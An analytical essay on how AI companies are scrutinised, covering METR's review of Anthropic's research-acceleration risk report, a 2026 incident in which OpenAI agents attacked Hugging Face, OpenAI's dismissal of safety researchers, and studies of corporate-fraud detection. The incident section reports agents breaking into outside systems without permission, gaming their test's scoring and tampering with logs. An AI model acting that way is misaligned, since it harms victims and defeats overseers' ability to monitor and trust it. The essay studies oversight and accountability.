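In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own comment, writing that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic seemed to have already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

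METR had criticised the February 2026 risk report more severely. It found weaknesses in the survey of how staff used the model, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating it completely. By November, METR believed something like this was happening.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

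These reviews are useful because they assess a company's conclusion separately from its reasons. A lay reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the February risk would not know that METR found the company's argument inadequate. This matters because the same weak argument might support a false conclusion about the next model.

However, readers could not check all of METR's criticisms themselves. The February report relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. The public saw only summaries of the survey results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

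### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, which METR replaced with a summary. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

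The redactions matter most for predictions about future progress. METR says it found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in data, computing power or new methods that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so readers have good reason to check this finding. But they have almost no way to do so because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

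Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

The argument is reasonable. A report that explained which techniques had accelerated Anthropic's research would help its competitors, and a faster race would leave everyone less time to prepare. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping the same facts secret, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. When a company has both safety and commercial reasons for a redaction, outsiders can't tell which led to it.

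METR says the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This is more of a problem because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team did not fully agree either, and another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

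Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but the ambiguity METR describes is a reason for caution. More commentators can't settle the question by rereading the public version, because they would all lack the same evidence and probably make similar mistakes.

A company may have less to redact from a review when the evaluator has seen less of its information. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions and asked only for minor changes. The later assessment had better terms and far more data, but its readers saw less of the evidence behind it.

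### The case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had described a way to reduce this dependence on trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, a practice she calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

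She thinks talk of auditing AI companies is somewhat premature. An auditor needs precise claims to check, and companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are usually too vague to confirm or disprove. The field also lacks settled methods for measuring that risk. Outside investigators should therefore spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more on producing new evidence, as scientists do.

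Cotra expects evidence transparency to have three benefits:

- **Companies could learn from one another.** Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private, so their researchers study each other's published documents. More detail would let them copy a safety measure and find out whether it works on their own models.
- **Outside scientists could take part in setting standards.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain than company employees from rapid progress. They might therefore accept a slower pace in return for more safety.
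- **The public could judge the evaluators.** An evaluator who publishes only a verdict may be careless or too friendly to the company. If evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods, other experts could identify the good ones.

Cotra says that anyone who carefully reads the report on the Hugging Face breach can interpret the events about as well as she can, although the investigators did not publish their code or the instructions they gave their AI agents. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, while METR spent eleven weeks on its Anthropic work. METR's wider access gave it a fuller picture, but the public saw less of the evidence behind its findings.

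Evidence transparency is harder to achieve when the evidence concerns the speed of research. The first benefit Cotra describes depends on competitors learning from what an evaluator publishes, which is what McCandlish fears. Everyone may become safer if competitors learn how a company monitors its agents, but they may all go faster if they learn how it doubled its pace of research. The argument for publication is therefore strongest for safeguards and incidents, and weaker for the causes of the acceleration that METR studied.

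Someone other than METR and Anthropic could still examine evidence that really can't be published. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report, and supports Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. This would let public officials test METR's conclusions without giving competitors the details.

### How to settle the question

When Anthropic releases the models for which METR saw only scores, outsiders could test them and check whether the index rose as fast as METR reported. McCandlish has also promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how quickly it is progressing. Neither the tests nor the analysis would independently establish what caused the speed-up, and outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's analysis of itself. To test METR's judgement on causes and bottlenecks, a second team would have to work from the same unredacted evidence without first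 seeing METR's conclusions.

The broader disagreement calls for a comparison planned in advance. Before the next inside assessment, several groups of outsiders would use only public material to record their estimates of the speed-up, its main cause and the likely bottlenecks. They would do this for several companies, including some that publish no figures. If their answers repeatedly matched what the assessors found, embedded evaluators would be much less necessary for this question. If outsiders did well only where a company had already published the number, someone inside would still need to check that number.

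## Who finds the problems first?

METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research because people were already asking about it. Misconduct and accidents are harder to study because nobody can investigate them until someone notices them. If dedicated monitors usually notice problems first, they should have more access, but if employees or victims do, it may matter more to protect the employees and listen to the victims.

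There are too few AI cases to settle this, but researchers have studied more than two hundred cases of corporate fraud.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. To remove frivolous claims, they dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Most of the companies settled without admitting anything, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

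The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first prompted the revelation. This was not always the person who became famous for it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. They also looked for hidden work by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, and credited one if bets against the company had risen unusually high before the news broke.

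In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Other people revealed the remaining 152.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
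| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The law gives auditors and the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, the main responsibility for catching this kind of fraud. Together they found 26 cases, as many as employees did.

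This is a poor result for the official watchdogs, but other professionals found most of what they missed. Short sellers, analysts, business journalists and industry regulators also study companies for a living. Together with the auditors and the SEC, they found 109 of the 152 cases, or 72%. The result therefore does not show that amateurs can replace the official watchdogs.

The employees' share is probably too low. The researchers credited the media whenever an article named no other source, so a secret tip from an employee would count as a journalist's discovery. The percentages also depend on how the researchers classified the cases, although employees came first in both versions of the study. In the earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), employees had 19% and auditors 14%.

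### Access and rewards

Dyck and colleagues explain the results partly by access. Employees, analysts and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, while a securities regulator has to go looking for it. In the researchers' statistical model, groups without inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to detect a given fraud. This disadvantage was no longer statistically significant when the model gave more weight to cases with larger penalties, perhaps because people put more effort into investigating a bigger story.

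That could encourage advocates of many independent watchers, since AI companies are famous enough to attract plenty of people to investigate them. But a listed company has to publish accounts, and a fraud may leave traces in them. If an AI agent misbehaves during an internal test, the only traces may be in the developer's logs.

Rewards also affect whether employees expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are more often available in health care, because the government pays for much of it. Employees revealed 41% of the health-care frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Frivolous suits were also less common in health care, so the rewards did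 not seem to encourage false accusations.

Auditors had much weaker incentives. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud someone else revealed. Journalists did better. Within a year, 18% of those who exposed a fraud had been promoted, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, though only 17 journalists had exposed one.

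### How much fraud nobody finds

All of these frauds came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many others did not. It uses the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes monitoring for some companies more than others. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large public companies.

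After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients all came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who did not want to inherit a hidden fraud, and journalists and short sellers were looking for the next Enron. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so no company could have improved its behavior in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

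The calculation is simple. The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share committing it, *F*, multiplied by the chance of detection, *d*:

- Former Andersen clients caught = *F* × *d*(Andersen)
- Other companies caught = *F* × *d*(others)

If *F* was the same for both groups, dividing the second line by the first cancels it and leaves *d*(others) ÷ *d*(Andersen). If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, *d*(Andersen) is 1 and the ratio is the normal chance of detection. University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* quotes Dyck as saying that the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud, so the normal chance of detection is about one in three.

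The researchers' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. The estimate depends on what counts as fraud. It is 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took formal action over a company's accounts. The researchers also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

Both assumptions could be wrong. The new scrutiny probably missed some frauds, especially since about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the new scrutiny caught only 80% of frauds, the normal chance of detection would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 26%. Other companies also came under more scrutiny after Enron, which would again make hidden fraud look rarer than it was.

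The error would go the other way if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with. Had they committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, the same figures would imply that half of all frauds are detected. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse, though on some measures they looked slightly better.

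The ranking of fraud detectors is therefore based on perhaps a third of the frauds that took place. The rest may be kinds of fraud that none of these groups is good at finding.

### Who noticed the AI incidents of 2026

The same questions apply to incidents where AI agents acted on real systems without permission. At Hugging Face, different people discovered different parts of the attack, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July.

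| What came to light | Who noticed | Who made it public | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | Hugging Face, on 16 July | 3 days |
| That OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI, on 20 July | OpenAI | 7 days to identify them |
| How the agents had worked together | OpenAI and three outside investigators | Both, in full reports on 26 August | 44 days |
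| Break-ins by Anthropic's models at three other organisations | Anthropic, when it searched its records after the Hugging Face breach | Anthropic | Months |

OpenAI had already revealed some of the details in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators.

In both incidents, a victim or the developer noticed the problem before any regulator, journalist or dedicated monitor did. But two cases are only weak evidence of a pattern. Even if outside monitors were the first to notice half of all such incidents, there would be a one-in-four chance that they were first in neither of these two. Anthropic also had no embedded evaluators until October, so its case provides little information about what they might have caught.

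Anthropic's discovery resembles the Andersen experiment in that a scandal made a company look harder at its own records and find older problems that nobody had noticed. OpenAI also spent months reviewing its agents' activities and notifying the organisations they had affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Normal monitoring at Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI, had therefore missed some incidents, but there is no comparison group from which to work out how many.

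Victims are also likely to notice mainly the disruptive incidents. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, but a smaller organisation might never have realised anything was wrong, or might have blamed a human hacker.

### What outside investigators added

Outsiders helped to explain the Hugging Face breach but did not discover it. The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators thought the agents were trying to understand how their test was scored more than to steal the answers.

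Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part, according to an excerpt discussed under the version on the forum LessWrong.

These findings matter for prevention. A company that thought its agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better. If the agents wanted to influence the scoring, the company also has to ask whether training rewards them for influencing it.

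It is harder to say how much of this the public would have learned anyway. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had used unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. It mainly blamed a highly capable research model that it used only internally. The company might have been less frank if outsiders had not been about to publish, but nobody can test that.

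The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI still shaped the inquiry by defining the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, although the scope given in Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) begins on 26 June. A reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

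METR has asked for much more access in future. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run every model involved to see whether the behaviour recurs. Ideally, someone would also retrain models without parts of their training data to find out which parts caused the behaviour. That could take a long time, so METR suggests that narrower inquiries establish the basic facts first.

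### What protection is worth to an employee

Employees were the most frequent outside source of fraud revelations. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, left under pressure or lost much of their responsibility as a result. More than a third of all employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous. The lawyer for a Xerox whistleblower said his client would never work in corporate America again.

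Legal protection for whistleblowers did not obviously help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to accept confidential complaints about their accounts and strengthened whistleblowers' protection against dismissal. The share of frauds revealed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues conclude that the protection had not made employees more willing to speak up.

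Part of the fall occurred because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% at the same time, which shrank everyone else's combined share. Without auditors, employees' share went from 19% (18 ÷ 94) to 17% (13 ÷ 76), so the law may have had little effect either way. The researchers suggest some possible reasons for this. A protected employee may keep the job but never get another promotion, and colleagues can still shun them. Protection also doesn't help if the fraud bankrupts the company.

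Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that confidentiality agreements also meant AI employees who spoke out could lose shares they had already earned. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to criticise their companies and for an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators and company boards.

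Rewarding whistleblowers might work better than protecting them, but the health-care approach would be hard to copy. It depends on the government recovering money, and the government would recover nothing from a warning about an AI model that has not hurt anyone. A share of the fines would not help much either, since 30% of the maximum fine under California's SB 53 would be only $300,000. By comparison, the three successful claimants in the fraud study received an average of $46.7 million.

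### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. They say they never disclosed anything confidential, so by their account they were not whistleblowers in the usual sense. Korbak was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni says he also worked on the case.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni and Korbak had argued for keeping the chain of thought readable so that people can monitor what a model is doing. During the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide the chain of thought, and Balesni helped write a similar one at OpenAI. Balesni says that he had permission to discuss the OpenAI proposal with Greenblatt and that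 he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

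The two sides disagree about the reasons:

- **OpenAI** says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.
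- **The researchers** say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni says it accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, to which she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier. She says that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

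Most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. But they had little evidence. OpenAI has mentioned a further breach of trust without describing it publicly, and companies sometimes have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

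Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, employees who talk to embedded evaluators may not know when a helpful answer becomes a leak. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules for talking to auditors. Such rules would help honest employees and make it easier to tell whether a company was using confidentiality as an excuse.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but so far it has not. On 22 October the company announced its monitoring pilot with METR and Redwood, and in November it signed its agreement with METR. Greenblatt now works for METR.

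### Records that would settle the question

A better answer would require a record of every incident in which an agent exceeded its permissions, including those that did no damage. For each one, the record would need to show:

- when the incident began, and when the first evidence of it appeared in anyone's logs;
- who first recognised the evidence, and whether they were an employee, an automated monitor, an outside evaluator or a victim;
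- when the company's leaders, the authorities, any victims and the public each found out;
- whether anyone had raised the problem earlier without getting a response.

These records would still leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Two teams could estimate how many by searching the same logs separately. Suppose the company finds 20 incidents and an outside team finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The outsiders found half of the company's 20, so they probably found about half of all the incidents, which means there were about 30. The two teams found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same incidents, as they might if they used the same AI model to search.

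METR's request to search training data for similar incidents would be a step towards such a count. Companies would have to store the logs where agents could not alter them, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to do that. Investigators would also need records from the victims, because a company's own logs might not show whether the company recognised a problem before or after someone complained.

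## What happens when dedicated watchers leave?

In April 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI companies on safety. He ran it alone and without funding, and according to a notice on the site, he stopped maintaining it in September 2025. How much scrutiny the public lost when he left depends on whether other people took over his work.

One website is too little evidence to answer the question, but researchers have studied similar departures that occurred when local newspapers closed, brokers dismissed their stock analysts and bank examiners refused to move to another city.

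### A scorecard run by one person

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) explained that he had listed actions AI companies could take to make their models safer, then used public information to check which ones they were taking. He rebuilt the resulting scorecard in May 2025. The 13 July version (AI Lab Watch, 2025) covers seven companies in seven categories. He weighted each category by its importance for safety and by how informative its criteria could be.

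Anthropic's overall score is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by the category's weight:

| Category | Anthropic's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44% | 27% | 11.9 |
| Preventing scheming (models that fake good behaviour to gain power) | 3% | 21% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 68% | 14% | 9.5 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 3% | 12% | 0.4 |
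| Sharing information on risks | 35% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 14% | 6% | 0.8 |
| **Overall** | | | **27%** |

Google DeepMind scored 21% and OpenAI 17%. None of the other four, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, scored above 5%.

Stein-Perlman called the weights and many of the scores judgement calls. The weights matter little at the top of the table, where equal weights would have given Anthropic 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The scores within each category are harder to defend, and one reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman admitted there that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, but he thought the numbers were better than any existing substitute.

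The available public information also limited what he could measure. When he launched the site, a commenter suggested that Google protected its secrets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find objective public criteria that would show it. In the July 2025 scorecard, Google DeepMind got 5% for security, barely more than Anthropic.

Besides the scorecard, Stein-Perlman kept pages on companies' commitments, their lapses of integrity and their lobbying, and studied Anthropic's certificate of incorporation to find out how much power its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, really had. On lobbying, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) reports that Google registered its position on SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Anthropic registered "Support If Amended", though Anthropic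 was neutral on the final version. Anyone could have looked these positions up, but few people would have collected them for every company and kept the list current.

### Reading the evaluation reports

Stein-Perlman's most specialised work was checking whether companies' test results supported their conclusions. In June 2025 he published AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which examined reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated that a model was safe.

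OpenAI's o3 model did well on one test of biological knowledge and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI said its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but did not say how it had reached that view or what result would change it. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it had based that conclusion on.

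He also complained about poor elicitation, meaning the companies had not got the best performance out of their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already got 0.51 out of the older version. Anthropic said the figures were not directly comparable, but did not say how much of the gap came from its own testing. Meta once concluded from low scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Other researchers reran its tests, letting the models use tools and reason before answering, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

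Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a company that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A criminal who can recognise a working answer can keep trying. Google DeepMind raised one score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it for several attempts.

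Stein-Perlman described his examples of bad elicitation as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic analysis, so the examples don't show how common the problem was. But readers can check the complaint about missing explanations by seeing whether the published reports give reasons.

By August 2025 the companies had changed their argument. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety therefore depended on blocking harmful requests and preventing theft of the models. An outsider can compare a test score with a human expert's, but will find it much harder to judge a security system whose details the company has good reason to hide. So even if he had carried on, he would probably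 have learned less from public reports than before.

### Who took over his work

Stein-Perlman does not seem to have explained publicly why he stopped. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry from June 2026, lists 20 issues of his newsletter, the last published nine months earlier. According to his profile on a copy of the Effective Altruism Forum, he is now researching donation opportunities.

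His comments in 2024 suggest some possible reasons for stopping. He had originally wanted the site to attract attention, but realised before the launch that it was not on track to do so. He would decide whether to keep spending most of his time on it based on feedback. He was also looking for an institution to house the project, and expected someone else to produce a scorecard better suited to the public, backed by a credible organisation and scored by recognised experts. He made these comments 17 months before he stopped, so his actual reasons may have been different.

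He was right that others would produce scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's has the organisation, experts and formal process he described, and readers can follow its grades over time. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from a D to an F and Meta rose from a D to a D+. The summer edition also reports that even the leading companies are retreating from earlier commitments, which AI Lab Watch used to track.

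METR tracks companies' safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of twelve companies, five more than were on Stein-Perlman's scorecard. But such comparisons need constant updating. This one describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge about safeguards.

His reading of evaluation reports has been harder to replace. In May 2025 he started a second website for it, AI Safety Claims Analysis, and wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that it was roughly the only such analysis he knew of. That October, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests clearly. Its method was more systematic than his, but it was a single study of chemical and biological tests in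 reports from spring 2025.

METR examines some risk reports in far more depth than he could, but it usually needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports between April 2025 and September 2026, and five were done in partnership with the developer. The sixth covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

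| Task | Who does it now | What seems to have lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading companies on safety | Future of Life Institute, SaferAI | Little |
| Comparing safety policies | METR | Little, if the comparison stays current |
| Checking whether test results support a company's conclusions | METR, for some companies; occasional academic papers | Regular, public reading of every major company's reports |
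| Tracking broken commitments | Future of Life Institute, journalists | One continuously updated list |
| Tracking lobbying | Journalists | Side-by-side comparison of companies' positions |

After September 2025, inside evaluation of AI companies, which requires their permission, grew rapidly. One kind of public tracking, which anyone with enough time and expertise could do, mostly stopped. It would therefore be misleading to say that scrutiny declined.

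Nobody appears to have measured whether AI Lab Watch changed any company's behaviour, either while it was running or after it stopped. Comparing companies before and after September 2025 would not answer the question, because California's governor signed SB 53, which contains new disclosure rules, that same month. If companies' reports improved the following year, the law would be at least as likely a cause as the bloggers' work.

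### When the money stops

Watchdogs with staff can lose their funding. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article based partly on Redwood's tax filings. Redwood had expenses of $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

The fall looks worse than it was because American non-profits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. A year with almost no revenue can therefore follow a year with a large grant, even though the organisation still has money to spend. Redwood's remaining assets would have lasted a little over two years at its 2024 rate of spending. Redwood was still working in 2026, when it and METR tested OpenAI's monitoring.

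These figures are also second-hand, and the article contains an arithmetic error elsewhere. It puts $37.8 billion at roughly seven times $336 million, when it is more than a hundred times as much. Anyone relying on the Redwood figures should check them against the filings.

A more serious risk is that several watchdogs could lose money at once. According to the article, Coefficient Giving's recommendations account for an estimated 30 to 40% of tracked funding for AI safety, and the field lost about $32 million a year in grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Organisations that share a donor can't be relied on to replace one another when that donor changes its priorities. METR is more secure now that it has large new funding commitments, but these don't help a one-person website.

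### When a local newspaper closes

Local newspapers are the closest parallel to AI Lab Watch, because they watch from outside and cannot punish anyone. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter studied what publicly listed companies did after a local newspaper closed, by looking at the penalties regulators imposed on the companies' local facilities, such as factories and shops, for breaking the law.

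The study compared the change at facilities that had lost a local newspaper with the change at facilities elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new federal law. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that violations became more serious, though a few very large fines can strongly affect the penalty figure.

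Newspapers may close in places that are already in decline, where struggling companies might break more rules anyway. Heese and his colleagues therefore tested whether local economic conditions, the local level of fraud or the condition of the companies could explain the result, and concluded that none did. The tests can't exclude every hidden difference between towns, but they make general decline a less likely explanation.

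The study's main weakness is that it counts only the violations that authorities caught. Newspapers may help regulators detect violations, so the share detected could fall when one closes, and the true effect may be larger than the measured one. For example, if that share fell by 5%, a 1.1% rise in recorded violations would mean that actual violations had risen by about 6% (1.011 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.064).

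Companies broke the law more after the newspaper closed, even though the regulators who had imposed every penalty in the data were still there. Perhaps a fine does a company less harm when nobody reads about it.

Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found something similar for local governments in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020). American cities and counties borrow by selling bonds, and their borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed. On a $100 million bond, that is an extra $50,000 to $110,000 in interest a year, which local taxpayers eventually pay.

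Local decline is an even more obvious explanation here, because lenders charge more to places with shrinking economies. So Gao and his colleagues compared counties that had lost a newspaper with neighbouring counties with similar economies, and still found the increase.

Lenders might charge more after a closure simply because they know less about the county, even if its officials behave as before. But government wages and deficits also rose after closures, and officials were more likely to sell bonds through a negotiated deal instead of open bidding. This suggests that management got worse too, although higher wages are not necessarily wasteful.

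Here, too, other people had reason to watch. Investors had money at stake, credit-rating agencies were paid to judge the bonds, and residents could go to meetings or write online. Borrowing costs still rose. Investors could protect themselves by charging a higher rate, but that didn't help the taxpayers who paid it.

### When analysts stop covering a company

*Do Analysts Matter for Governance?* (2015), by Tao Chen, Jarrad Harford and Chen Lin, studied companies that lost analysts because stockbroking firms closed or merged, and compared them with companies that kept their analysts. Unlike a newspaper, which may close because of its town's problems, a stockbroking firm rarely closes because of one company its analysts follow, so these companies lost analysts for reasons that had nothing to do with how the companies were run.

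Managers behaved worse after their company lost an analyst. Chief executives received more pay than their company's characteristics would predict. Their companies were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value and to manipulate their reported earnings. Shareholders also valued the companies' cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste more of it.

Most of these effects occurred at companies that had few analysts to begin with or faced little competition. Losing one analyst made much less difference at companies with many, so other watchers seem to make up for the loss if there are enough of them.

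Losing one analyst matters more when there are few of them. Suppose each analyst has a 20% chance of noticing a problem, independently of the others. With three analysts, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, and losing one reduces it to 36%. With 20 analysts, losing one reduces the chance only from 98.8% to 98.6%. Twenty real analysts would do worse than this, because they would miss some of the same problems.

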